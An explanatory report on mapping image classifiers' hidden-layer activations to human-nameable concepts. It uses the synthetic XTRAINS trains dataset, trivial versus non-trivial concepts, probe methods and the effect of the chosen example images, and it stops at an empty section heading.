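# Explaining image classifiers by mapping hidden-layer activations to concepts

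## Classifiers, hidden layers and concepts

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "fire engine". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through thousands of intermediate numbers that nobody chose or named. In concept mapping, a researcher searches a trained network's intermediate numbers for traces of a property that people can recognise and name, such as stripes, and then tries to explain the network's decisions in terms of such properties.

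### From pixels to a class score

A computer stores a colour picture as a block of numbers, with one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. *Image Classification with CNNs*, a set of Stanford course slides (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), uses the example of a 32 × 32 pixel picture, which has 3,072 numbers. A convolutional network passes small filters over this block. Each filter is a block of numbers called weights, 5 × 5 × 3 in this example. At each position, the network multiplies the filter's 75 weights by the 75 picture values beneath them, sums the products and adds a constant. An activation function then turns this sum into a single number, called an activation. ReLU, the usual choice of function, replaces negative values with zero.

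A 5 × 5 filter fits into a 32 × 32 picture at 28 × 28 positions, so one filter produces a 28 × 28 grid of activations, called an activation map or channel. Six filters produce six maps, or 4,704 activations, and the next layer applies its own filters to these maps in the same way. The layers near the end are fully connected, which means that every neuron uses all the activations of the layer before. The last layer outputs one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the label.

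A neuron is the unit that outputs a single activation, though some authors also call a whole filter a neuron. A layer is a set of neurons at the same stage of the computation, and the layers between the picture and the scores are the hidden layers. A layer's activation vector lists all its activations in a fixed order, and is a single point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has neurons. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) write $f_l$ for the function that turns the picture $x$ into the activation vector $f_l(x)$ at layer $l$, and $h_{l,k}$ for the rest of the network, which turns that vector into the score for class $k$. Unless some connection bypasses the layer, all the information the later layers receive about the picture is in that vector, which is why people search for concepts there.

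Training starts with random weights and adjusts them over many labelled pictures to reduce errors in the final label. No step assigns a meaning to a neuron. Even so, according to the textbook chapter *Learned Features*, the first convolutional layers come to respond to edges and simple textures, and the last ones to objects and parts of objects. This tendency applies to whole layers and doesn't determine what an individual neuron's activation represents.

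Convolutional networks dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, but transformers, a different design, have since overtaken them in much of the field. Convolutional networks are still widely used, partly because they need fewer parameters on small datasets (Göller, Amjad and colleagues, 2026, *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*). Transformers also have layers of activations, so the same terms apply to them.

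### Where and what

The best-known way to explain a classifier's decision is a heatmap, which colours each region of the image by its importance for the class score. The simplest heatmap, a saliency map, uses the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, weights each activation map in a convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map. It then adds up the weighted maps, sets negative values to zero and resizes the result to match the image. Other methods alter parts of the image and measure how the output changes.

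All of these methods produce a location. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this from identifying what the model responds to there. The pixels in a bright region have a colour, a texture, a shape and usually some object in them, and the heatmap does not separate these. In the paper's example, a standard network, ResNet50, labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". The heatmap marks a region but does not explain the error. The paper's method, also called CRAFT, breaks the activations down into recurring components, and the two most influential ones in this picture matched "dirt" and "ski pants". Dirt is common in pictures of the class "shovel", and people tend to wear ski pants when they shovel snow, which helps explain the mistake. People named the components after looking at sample crops for each one, and these names can be wrong.

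Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, write that the problem arises in cases like this one, where what a person sees in the highlighted area differs from the feature the network detected. Kim and colleagues also object on practical grounds that each heatmap applies to only one picture. If the ears are brighter in one cat photograph than in another, the user still can't tell how much ears matter for "cat" in general, and has no way to ask. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives examples of questions users would rather ask, such as whether the "human" concept mattered or which of two concepts mattered more.

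### What counts as a concept

A concept is a property of images that people can name and recognise, such as a part, a colour, a texture, an object or a kind of thing. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) defines it similarly, as a high-level attribute of the data whose meaning a human fixes, and notes that other definitions are in use. Kim and colleagues define each concept with examples. For "curly", the analyst collects pictures of curly hair and curly textures. The concept need not be one of the network's class labels or appear in the annotations of its training data.

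*Interpreto* (2025), which presents a software library for explaining transformers, instead defines concepts as interpretable features that the model uses. This suits methods that first find features in the network and then name them. But it makes the question "does the network use this concept?" trivial, because a feature the network doesn't use wouldn't count as a concept. Under the human-centred definition, stripes are a concept even if no network has learned to detect them, so whether a particular network represents or uses them is still an open question.

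### Explaining a network or rebuilding it

A classifier can also have the concepts built in. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts from the picture, then predicts the label from those concepts alone (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, *Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2020). It computes $f(g(x))$, where $g$ maps the picture $x$ to concept values and $f$ maps those values to the label. The paper's main example is a model that grades arthritis from knee x-rays using ten clinical concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. A radiologist who thinks the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can overwrite that value and see whether the grade changes.

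The constraint had little effect on accuracy. On the x-rays, the jointly trained bottleneck model had a slightly lower root mean square error than a standard network (0.418 against 0.441). On a task with 200 bird species and 112 attributes such as wing colour, it mislabelled 19.9% of the pictures, compared with 17.5% for the standard network.

In its original form, the concept bottleneck method needs training images labelled with concepts as well as classes. It also produces a new network, so it can't explain a classifier already in use. The bottleneck doesn't guarantee that the concept values mean what their names suggest. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes leakage, in which the concept values carry extra information about the image and the final stage relies on that information instead of on the concepts.

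Concept mapping is a "post hoc" method, meaning that it leaves the network unchanged and works on its activations afterwards. The risk is that the activations may not encode the concept. When Koh and colleagues used a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as its input, to predict the bird attributes from the standard network, it got 9.3% of them wrong, compared with 3.1% for the bottleneck model.

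In 2009 Kumar and colleagues used concepts to classify faces, and Lampert and colleagues used them to classify animals, but end-to-end neural networks soon became more accurate than both. Heatmaps then became the standard way to explain those networks. In 2017 Bau and colleagues matched individual filters with labelled concepts, and Kim and colleagues looked for concepts as directions in the activation space of a whole layer. Both methods required people to supply the concepts. In 2019 Ghorbani and colleagues published ACE, which discovers candidate concepts by clustering image segments. CRAFT refined the discovery and added a heatmap for each concept. More recently, researchers have turned to sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation vector as a few active components from a large set. Others now test the explanations themselves. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) measures how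 concept explanations behave when the input changes slightly, and warns that they can depend heavily on the choice of example images and layer.

### The trains

Concept explanations are hard to check on photographs because nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture one of a zebra. De Sousa Ribeiro, Krippahl and Leite (2020) avoided this problem in *Explainable Abstract Trains Dataset* by drawing their own pictures. Their dataset, XTRAINS, contains 500,000 images of 152 × 152 pixels, each showing one simple train against a fragment of a photograph. Each train has a locomotive and one to four wagons, which vary in length, walls, roof, wheels and load. The train may be tilted by up to 30 degrees, and up to a tenth of its pixels may be missing.

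The dataset comes with an ontology, a formal list of concepts with logical statements of how they relate. Put into plain words, the concepts that matter most are these:

| Concept | What the picture has to contain |
|---|---|
| PassengerCar | a wagon with at least one circle inside |
| FreightWagon | a wagon with shapes inside that are not circles |
| EmptyWagon | a wagon with nothing inside |
| LongWagon | a wagon of the longer of the two lengths (34 pixels, not 24) |
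| ReinforcedCar | a wagon with two walls on each side |
| OpenRoofCar | a wagon with an open top |
| WarTrain | a reinforced car and a passenger car |
| EmptyTrain | one or more wagons, all of them empty |
| PassengerTrain | a long passenger car, or at least two passenger cars |
| FreightTrain | at least two freight wagons |
| LongTrain | at least two long wagons, or at least three wagons of any length |
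| LongFreightTrain | a train that is both a LongTrain and a FreightTrain |
| RuralTrain | an empty wagon, a passenger car or freight wagon, and no long wagon |
| MixedTrain | a freight wagon, a passenger car and an empty wagon |

The ontology has three top-level classes. TypeA is any WarTrain or EmptyTrain, written TypeA ≡ WarTrain ⊔ EmptyTrain. TypeB is any PassengerTrain or LongFreightTrain, and TypeC is any RuralTrain or MixedTrain. A WarTrain is TypeA whatever else is in the picture, but a reinforced car makes a train a WarTrain only if the train also has a passenger car. One wagon can be both, because every wagon is exactly one of empty, passenger or freight, and whether it is reinforced is a separate property. A single double-walled wagon with a circle in it is therefore enough to make a WarTrain.

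De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite, in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI* (2021), trained three convolutional networks on these pictures, one per class, with 25,000 images each. Each network detects whether a picture belongs to its class, with about 99% accuracy. The training images were labelled only by class, with no labels for wagons, circles or walls. If a heatmap for the TypeA network highlighted one wagon, the network could be responding to the wagon's double walls, the circle inside it or its length, and only some of these are relevant to TypeA.

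### Three questions about a concept

Explaining a network's decision with a concept raises three separate questions. The first is whether the concept predicts the class in the data. This concerns only the labelled pictures, and one could answer it without a network by counting how often the concept and the class occur together. The concept need not cause the class. Koh and colleagues imagine swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it, but still helps to predict the grade. The second question is whether the network represents the concept, meaning that one can read the concept from the activations. Researchers test this by training a probe on some pictures and measuring its accuracy on others. The third is whether the network uses the concept, so that changing it in the activations would change the output.

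LongTrain predicts TypeC even though being long does not make a train TypeC, because most TypeC trains in the dataset are long. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite attribute this to a bias in the dataset, but it follows partly from the definitions, since a MixedTrain needs three different wagons and any three wagons make a LongTrain. They trained small networks to read eleven concepts from the activations, using 800 example pictures per concept. These networks could read LongTrain from the TypeC network, but they could not read OpenRoofCar, which plays no part in any of the three classes, from any of the classifiers. LongWagon helps to define TypeB, but it was harder to extract from the TypeB network than other relevant concepts, apparently because LongTrain and PassengerTrain made it redundant.

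So LongTrain predicts TypeC, and the TypeC network represents it, but whether the network uses it is still unknown. Length itself may raise the TypeC score, in which case the network has learned a shortcut and will tend to misclassify long trains with the wrong wagons. Or the network may detect the three kinds of wagon that a MixedTrain needs, and the probe may derive the train's length from those signals. A probe could score equally well in both cases. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) warn more generally in *From Neural Activations to Concepts* that, because a probe is trained separately from the network, it may detect a mere correlation between activations and concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly describes the claims of concept-based methods as typically correlational. To distinguish the two cases, one has to alter the length signal in the activations and see whether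 the TypeC score changes.

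## Which concepts settle a class by themselves and which do not

Every WarTrain is TypeA by definition, so recognising a WarTrain is enough to classify the train. LongTrain is also associated with a class, since most TypeC trains are long, but a viewer who recognises a LongTrain still knows little about whether it is TypeC.

A concept is trivial for a class if its presence alone determines the class, or very nearly does. It is non-trivial if it bears on the class only in combination with other concepts, or only through a correlation in the data. A trivial concept may still be hard to recognise, because "trivial" describes only the step from the concept to the class. For example, to recognise a WarTrain, a viewer has to find both double walls and a circle, which takes more work than spotting an open roof.

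These are working definitions, because the field has no agreed terms for the distinction, though some papers use similar words. To prevent "trivial shortcuts", *Concept Flow Models* (2026) discards candidate concepts that contain the name of a class. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, writes of "non-trivial" relations between concepts, which is close to the sense used here. "Non-trivial concept" can also mean something different, a concept too complicated for a linear model to capture.

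### A logical test of relevance

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite give a formal test for whether a concept bears on a class at all. Their ontology has a fixed part $T$, which holds general statements such as "every WarTrain is TypeA". To this one can add a set $A$ of simple facts, or denials of simple facts, about a particular train and its wagons. Concept $C_1$ is relevant to concept $C_2$ if there is some set $A$ for which three conditions hold, where $x$ is a train that the ontology does not yet mention:

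$$(T, A) \not\models C_2(x)$$

$$(T, A \cup \{C_1(x)\}) \models C_2(x)$$

$$(T, A \cup \{C_1(x)\}) \not\models \bot$$

The sign $\models$ means "logically implies", and $\bot$ is a contradiction. So the facts in $A$ must leave the class open, adding the concept must settle it, and the concept must not contradict those facts. Without the last condition, a concept could pass the test just by contradicting $A$, because a contradiction implies everything. For example, "EmptyTrain" would count as relevant to TypeC because adding it to the description of a train with a circle in a wagon creates a contradiction.

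A concept is trivial if it passes with $A$ empty, meaning that no other facts are needed. The second condition then reduces to every $C_1$ being a $C_2$. WarTrain is trivial for TypeA. A reinforced car is not, since a double-walled wagon full of triangles does not by itself make a train a WarTrain. It does if $A$ contains the fact that the train also has a passenger car. Likewise, a passenger car is relevant to TypeA because it completes a WarTrain when $A$ contains the fact that the train has a reinforced car. A passenger car is also relevant to TypeB and TypeC, since adding a second passenger car makes the train TypeB, and adding a freight wagon and an empty wagon makes it TypeC.

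| Concept | Class | What else has to hold | Link to the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| WarTrain | TypeA | nothing | trivial |
| PassengerTrain | TypeB | nothing | trivial |
| ReinforcedCar | TypeA | a passenger car | non-trivial, through the definition |
| LongTrain | TypeB | at least two freight wagons | non-trivial, through the definition |
| PassengerCar | TypeC | for example, a freight wagon and an empty wagon | non-trivial, through the definition |
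| LongTrain | TypeC | length is never a condition | non-trivial, through correlation only |
| OpenRoofCar | all three | an open roof is never a condition | none |

Knowing that a train belongs to one type does not determine whether it also belongs to either of the other two, because the ontology allows a train to have several types. A train with two passenger cars, one of them double-walled, is both TypeA and TypeB. This is why de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite could train a separate yes-or-no network for each type. In an ordinary single-label classifier, a concept that settles one class also rules out the others.

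Some concepts matter when they are absent. A RuralTrain cannot have a long wagon, so a train with an empty wagon and a freight wagon counts as a RuralTrain if none of its wagons is long. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite therefore count LongWagon among the concepts relevant to TypeC. They also count FreightWagon as relevant to TypeA, though only because it helps rule out an EmptyTrain. To capture such cases, one has to apply the formal test to the absence of the concept.

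The paper rightly treats OpenRoofCar as irrelevant to all three types, but its definition of relevance is slightly too broad and, read literally, would include it. For example, if a train has two freight wagons, one long and one short, and both have roofs, then it is a FreightTrain but may or may not be a LongTrain. If we add that the train has an open-roofed wagon, this must be a third wagon. Three wagons make a LongTrain, and a train that is both long and freight is TypeB. The open roof therefore meets the definition, but only because it implies a third wagon, and any other property that implied one would do the same. Fixing the number of wagons in advance would prevent this.

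### From implication to frequency

Nobody has an ontology for photographs that says exactly what makes something a zebra. What one can do is count. Two proportions matter, and people confuse them easily. $P(\text{class} \mid \text{concept})$ is the share of pictures with the concept that belong to the class. $P(\text{concept} \mid \text{class})$ is the share of pictures of the class that show the concept. Take some invented counts for 500 pictures of a class and 500 other pictures:

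| Concept | Pictures of the class | Other pictures | P(class given concept) | P(concept given class) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 480 | 5 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| B | 450 | 300 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| C | 470 | 200 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| B and C together | 440 | 10 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

Concept A behaves like a trivial concept. A picture has a 0.50 chance of belonging to the class before we look at any concept. Finding A raises that chance to 0.99, while finding B raises it only to 0.60. The last column does not show this difference because A, B and C are all common in the class.

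B and C together do almost as well as A, which doesn't follow from their separate scores. If B and C occurred independently in the other pictures, about 120 of those pictures would show both (300 × 200 / 500), and the pair would reach only 440 / 560, or 0.79. In fact, only 10 show both. The pair does well because the combination is rare outside the class, and an analyst who ranked concepts one at a time would miss it. The reinforced car and the passenger car work the same way, except that their combination settles the class by definition.

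The figure of 0.99 also depends on the even split between the class and everything else. By Bayes' rule, with $Y$ for the class and $c$ for the concept,

$$P(Y \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid Y)\,P(Y)}{P(c \mid Y)\,P(Y) + P(c \mid \text{not } Y)\,P(\text{not } Y)}$$

If the class makes up only 1% of pictures and A stays as common as before inside and outside it, $P(Y \mid c)$ drops to 0.49. A concept that nearly settles the class in a balanced test set can therefore be right only about half the time in use, where the class may be rare. WarTrain doesn't have this problem because every WarTrain is TypeA, however rare TypeA trains become.

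Several methods start from the other proportion, $P(\text{concept} \mid \text{class})$. *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* (2025) applies a probe for each concept to a layer's activations, then averages the probe's predicted probabilities over all pictures of a class to estimate how common the concept is in that class. *Providing Error Detection for Deep Learning Image Classifiers Using Self-Explainability* (2022) defines a concept as explaining a class if it exists in the pictures of that class. By this definition, "circle" and "red" explain the traffic sign "Prohibited for all vehicles", although speed limit signs in much of Europe are also round and red-rimmed. On the trains, the locomotive would explain TypeA, TypeB and TypeC, since every train has one.

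LongTrain has the same problem to a lesser degree. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues drew the number of wagons from a symmetrical distribution, so half of all trains have three or four wagons and count as long. A few two-wagon trains also count as long because both their wagons are long. Knowing that most TypeC trains are long is therefore weak evidence about TypeC until we know how much more common long trains are in TypeC than among the other trains.

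### Which classes are the alternatives

Whether a concept settles a class by itself depends on which other classes the classifier has to distinguish it from. In *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts*, Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde (2023) break "zebra" down into "horselike" and "striped". If a classifier knows only zebras and horses, "striped" is a trivial concept, meaning that it is enough to identify a zebra. If the classifier knows only zebras and tigers, "striped" is useless and "horselike" is trivial. If it knows all three animals, it needs both concepts to identify a zebra, because tigers are also striped and horses are also horselike.

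The overlap also occurs in real networks. *MACE* (2020), which presents a method for extracting concepts from image classifiers, includes a zebra picture whose striped region matched a concept illustrated by a tiger's stripes. The ratio $P(c \mid Y) / P(c \mid Z)$ measures how much a concept $c$ helps in choosing between two classes $Y$ and $Z$. The concept nearly settles the choice if the ratio is very large, and doesn't help if the ratio is near 1, however often the concept appears in both classes.

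Räz's example is a network that sorts pictures of cats, dogs and cows. Horns are useful for recognising cows because cats and dogs have none. Paws separate cats and dogs from cows, but not from each other. If someone adds goats to the classes, horns alone no longer identify a cow. Herdt and Otero Baguer's method takes the alternative class into account by explaining why a network predicts one class over another.

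In the table of invented counts, the label "other pictures" does not specify which classes the 500 pictures come from. If they were a random mix, A might be something as broad as stripes, and replacing them with pictures that resemble the class could raise its count from 5 to several hundred. An analyst who calls a concept trivial should say which classes they measured it against.

### Repeating the label

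If someone asks why the network called a train TypeA, the answer "because it is a WarTrain" mostly replaces one name with another. It is correct and excludes the other route to TypeA, an EmptyTrain, but a person who doesn't know what a WarTrain is still won't know what to look for in the picture. With the answer "because one wagon has double walls and another has a circle in it", they would know what to look for and could check whether it is there.

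Builders of concept bottleneck models often ask a language model to list concepts for each class, and some of the answers contain the class itself, which is an extreme form of this problem. *Language in a Bottle* (2022) deletes "a cake made of carrot" as a concept for the class "carrot cake". Where it can, it replaces the class name with a broader word, so "leaves of the orange dahlia are long and narrow" becomes "leaves of the flower are long and narrow". In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues compare phrases using embeddings from two text encoders and delete every concept whose similarity to a class name exceeds 0.85. They write that keeping the classes among the concepts "would defeat the purpose of an explanation".

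*CEIR* (2023), by contrast, deliberately keeps class-related concepts, tagged with the class label. It aims to produce a list of concept values that represents the image well, so a concept that nearly copies the label is useful. The two policies are compatible, because a concept too trivial to explain a classification can still help describe the image.

All these filters compare words, so they can miss a trivial concept that shares no words with the class. "WarTrain" and "TypeA" share no words, so a search for class names would keep WarTrain. The search can also delete harmless concepts. If one of the classes is the fruit "orange", the search removes the colour orange from the explanation of every other class. Finding trivial concepts reliably requires the definitions or the counts.

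### Concepts that expose a bias

A non-trivial concept can also be informative because it exposes a feature that should not influence the decision. Holmberg and colleagues give two examples from the papers they reviewed. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the players' jerseys mattered more than the ball for predicting "basketball". Wang and colleagues (2020) considered a training set in which every stop sign stands on a pole. A method that looks for necessary concepts may then report the pole as one, and a network trained on these pictures may miss a stop sign without a pole. The pole is far from sufficient, since most other traffic signs have one too, but it still causes harm because its $P(\text{concept} \mid \text{class})$ is 1.

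Background snow is harder to classify under these definitions. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) mentions the well-known example of a network that may learn to tell huskies from wolves by the snow behind them. In a sufficiently lopsided set of photographs, snow could score 0.99, the same as concept A. It would still be odd to call snow trivial, because it nearly settles the class only in that set and would fail in the next one. This report counts such a concept as non-trivial and linked to the class only through correlation. Counts from a single dataset can therefore never prove a concept trivial. One also needs to know what the class means, or to count again on pictures from elsewhere.

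Freiesleben similarly sorts the features a network might use to tell sweaters from shoes. Some features define the class, such as the shape of the object. Others are likely cues, some of which people use (shoelaces) and some of which they ignore (a texture typical of sweaters). Spurious features, such as a colour or a background, are linked to the class only in the particular dataset. Whether a feature is part of the definition is separate from whether it settles the class. A reinforced car is part of the definition of a WarTrain but doesn't settle the class by itself. Shoelaces are not part of the definition of a shoe, since slippers have none, but they would settle a choice between shoes and sweaters almost every time.

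d'Aquin (2023), in *Finding Concept Representations in Neural Networks with Self-Organizing Maps*, turns the search for such concepts into a way of looking for bias, which he describes as the use of information that should not be relevant to the decision. One of his networks reads painters' biographies and predicts whether a major museum shows their work. Being French is no part of having a painting in a museum. If the activations separate French painters from the rest, and do so more clearly in the layers near the output, d'Aquin takes this as an indication of how far that bias is present in the network. In his maps of the activations, the concept did seem to stand out more in the last hidden layer than in the first layer. This is a reason to investigate and falls short of a finding of bias, because a network can represent a concept without using it.

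### What networks learn about relations between concepts

The relations described so far hold between concepts and classes in the data or in a definition. Räz argues that networks learn some of them without being instructed to. He starts from Gottlob Frege's distinction between the extension of a concept, which is the collection of things it applies to, and its meaning. Pictures labelled "cat" give the network part of that concept's extension. For Räz, the network also has part of its meaning if it represents inferential relations, such as that a cat is an animal and usually has four legs and fur. This requires only an ability, and Räz makes no claim about mental states or consciousness.

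Räz's evidence comes from concepts that are not themselves classes but help the network recognize several classes. Bau and colleagues reported that a network trained to classify scenes had learned to detect airplanes, which it needed for "airfield" and "hangar", although "airplane" was not one of its training labels. A network that classifies animals may likewise learn fur, paws and eyes because both cats and dogs have them. If this is right, Räz concludes, the network has learned a non-trivial relation between concepts, and therefore some information about their meaning as well as their extension.

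Such shared concepts are also non-trivial in the sense defined above. If airplanes are equally common in pictures of airfields and hangars, and the network is given equally many pictures of each, then an airplane cannot raise the probability of either class above one half. The network needs something else, such as a roof overhead, to tell them apart. Airplanes are also not part of the definition of either place, since both can be empty.

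Räz stresses that the weak point of the argument is the name "airplane". People specify or recognise the concept through a limited set of pictures, and many concepts fit the same pictures. Where a person sees an airplane, the network may have detected a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Räz connects this with the philosopher W. V. Quine's point that examples alone do not fix what a word refers to. A tube with bars would help to recognise airfields and hangars just as well, so the relation could be real even if the name is wrong. He suggests that combining several methods and using synthetic datasets would help to some extent. The trains are a synthetic dataset, and their makers can vary one feature of a wagon while holding the others fixed.

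Freiesleben is more sceptical, though partly about a different claim. He reads Räz as finding compelling evidence that individual units of a network represent concepts, but Räz more carefully writes that concepts are not, or not only, represented by individual neurons. They are not far apart on the broader issue, since Freiesleben also thinks it likely that networks learn some human concepts, along with others that people do not use. His evidence for the others is adversarial examples, pictures altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change the network's label. He also points out that networks estimate probabilities without regard to what causes what. When all errors count equally, a classifier does best by choosing the class with the highest $P(Y \mid X)$, where $X$ stands for the pixels. Any feature that improves this estimate can help, whether it defines the class, results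 from it or merely accompanies it. Training therefore does not require the network to distinguish an airplane's relation to "hangar" from a pole's relation to "stop sign".

Holmberg and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the theory of explanation. They use Judea Pearl's three levels of causal questions: what an observation suggests ("What if I see?"), what an action would change ("What if I do?"), and how things would have turned out if someone had acted differently. They argue that a network trained on labeled pictures can be used to answer only the first kind. They discuss an experiment by Chen and colleagues with five kinds of scene, including bedrooms and stables, and seven kinds of thing that might appear in them. If a picture contains a bed and a person, one can explain that the model classified it as a bedroom rather than a stable because of them. This describes how the model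 associates inputs with outputs, but it doesn't imply that putting a bed in a real stable would make it a bedroom. In the nine papers they reviewed, Holmberg and colleagues found that contrastive and counterfactual explanations hold only for the model in isolation, and that the papers hardly discuss this limit.

The limit concerns the world outside the network, and there it seems right. Researchers can intervene on the network itself, so they can answer "What if I do?" when the question is about its activations. But even if suppressing the signal for "bed" lowered the score for "bedroom", this would only show that the network relies on beds. Readers of the explanation must use their own knowledge of bedrooms to judge whether the network should rely on beds when it classifies bedrooms and stables in use.

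## Choosing the concepts and the example images

An analyst chooses the concepts before sorting them into trivial and non-trivial ones. The analyst can list them before looking inside the network, or use the activations to group similar image pieces and then name the groups.

### Naming first or naming afterwards

An analyst who lists the concepts in advance knows what each one means and can ask a precise question, such as whether an open roof matters. But every concept needs a set of labelled pictures, and the answers cover only the concepts the analyst thought of. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) object that the number of possible concepts is unlimited and that people may pick the wrong ones. For example, someone who had listed ball, hoop and court for basketball images would never have asked about the jerseys, which their method, ACE,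 ranked above the ball.

Discovery avoids the labelling and can turn up such surprises, but it returns groups of image pieces, and somebody still has to say what each group has in common. When Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to describe each group in one word, on average 56% chose the most frequent word or a synonym. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". The choice of word matters later, because whether the network uses faces and whether it uses people have to be tested separately.

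*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes the same trade-off for networks built with a concept layer. Human labels provide control and trust but are expensive, while concepts learned without labels scale easily but are less reliable. For a network that already exists, discovery can propose concepts and labelled pictures can then test them. Discovery alone is not enough, because some concepts never appear as a piece of a picture. For example, a RuralTrain must have no long wagon, and a crop of the image cannot show that the whole train lacks one.

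### Where the names come from

People who name concepts in advance have taken them from four kinds of source.

| Source | What it supplies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Domain ontology | names, plus logical links to the classes | few subjects have one |
| Expert's list | the concepts that specialists use for the same decision | leaves out shortcuts that no specialist would take |
| Hierarchy derived from Wikipedia | a very large stock of names, from general to specific | many names refer to nothing visible |
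| Language model | short phrases for almost any class, within seconds | typical attributes, which may be wrong for the pictures at hand |

Of these sources, only an ontology lets an analyst deduce that a concept is trivial; the others require counting or judgement. An expert's list, such as the ten clinical concepts in Koh and colleagues' x-ray model, contains the concepts that should matter. This makes it a good standard for judging a network, but it is unlikely to help find the network's mistakes. For example, a radiologist's list would not reveal that a network relied on the lettering at the edge of an x-ray.

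The Wikipedia hierarchy suits a search in which nobody knows beforehand what a neuron responds to, and *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (2023) uses it this way. But the hierarchy's size makes it more likely that one of its names fits a neuron by chance.

Language models are the newest source of concepts. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed papers up to July 2023 and found such textual concepts only in networks designed around them. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, use them to explain classifiers without changing the classifiers. They ask gpt-4o-mini for exactly 25 visual concepts per class, each two or three words long, covering parts, textures, shapes, contexts and actions. The prompt forbids the class name and its synonyms. A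 first filter deletes vague words such as "object", repeated phrases and most phrases that share a word with the class name.

A second filter uses CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures that scores how well a phrase fits an image. It ranks the phrases by their similarity to the average of up to 100 pictures of the class, and drops any phrase whose similarity to a better-ranked one reaches 0.80. If fewer than 25 phrases remain, the language model runs again. The ranking favours concepts that are typical of the class, meaning those with a high $P(\text{concept} \mid \text{class})$. It does not reward phrases for distinguishing the class from similar ones, and concepts unrelated to the class rarely make the list.

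### Positive and negative examples

To compare a concept with activations, the analyst needs positive example images, which show the concept, and negative ones, which do not. A probe learns whatever separates the two sets. If all the negative examples for PassengerCar are empty trains, a probe that detects any shape inside a wagon will do as well as one that detects circles. The negative examples therefore also need to include wagons with triangles in them.

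Random sampling does not fully solve the problem. A train with four wagons has more chances to include a passenger car than a train with one, so randomly drawn positives will tend to be longer than randomly drawn negatives. A probe could then beat chance by detecting length. For the trains, the remedy is to match the two sets for number of wagons. Matching is harder for photographs, where the best negative would be the same photograph without the concept. Image generators can now produce such negatives. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to change a single attribute in pictures of birds, for example a plain breast to a spotted one, while keeping the bird, its pose and the background the same. They checked the edits with an attribute classifier and removed failures by hand.

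The number of example images needed depends on the probe. Ghorbani and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues' experience that 10 to 20 images per concept are enough to find a direction in activation space. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite used 800 per concept for their probes, which are small neural networks and have more weights to fit. Measuring a probe's accuracy requires additional images that were not used to train it. With only 20 test images, each error changes the measured accuracy by five percentage points.

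### The probe dataset changes the explanation

Most researchers take their example images from an existing collection with concept labels, called a probe dataset. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how much the choice of probe dataset matters. They explained the same network, a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images). Both datasets have labels for objects and their parts.

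The first step was to fit a weighted sum of concept labels to the network's predictions. For the class "arena/hockey", the concepts with the largest weights were grandstand, goal and ice rink when using ADE20k, and plaything and road when using Pascal. For "corn-field", they were field and plant with ADE20k, while the Pascal list included tyre and dog.

Next they labelled 123 neurons using the method of Bau and colleagues. The two datasets gave very different labels to 60 neurons according to the main text, but 69 according to the appendix, which lists them all. For example, neuron 239 was labelled "pool table" with one dataset and "horse" with the other. Both labels could in principle be correct if a neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts, but only 7 of the 69 neurons responded strongly to both of their labelled concepts.

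The third comparison was between concept activation vectors, the directions that linear probes find for concepts. For 32 concepts common enough in both datasets, the ADE20k vector and the Pascal vector were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction. Yet each vector detected its concept well on its own dataset. The low similarity is weaker evidence of a difference than it looks, because many directions in a layer with hundreds of neurons can separate the same two sets of pictures. Two vectors can therefore be nearly perpendicular and still classify most images the same way. Applying each vector to the other dataset's pictures would be a more direct test.

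Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20k images. Pictures that the network labels "bedroom" tend to show whole rooms in ADE20k, but a person or animal on a bed in Pascal. To measure how far such differences limit any explanation, Ramaswamy and colleagues retrained only the network's last layer on each probe dataset to reproduce the network's original predictions. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of them on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal, even though it could use all the network's features. They recommend a probe dataset that resembles the training data, but acknowledge that few labelled collections exist. The 2026 ConceptSMILE study gives a similar warning, which suggests that the problem persists.

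### Concepts harder to learn than classes

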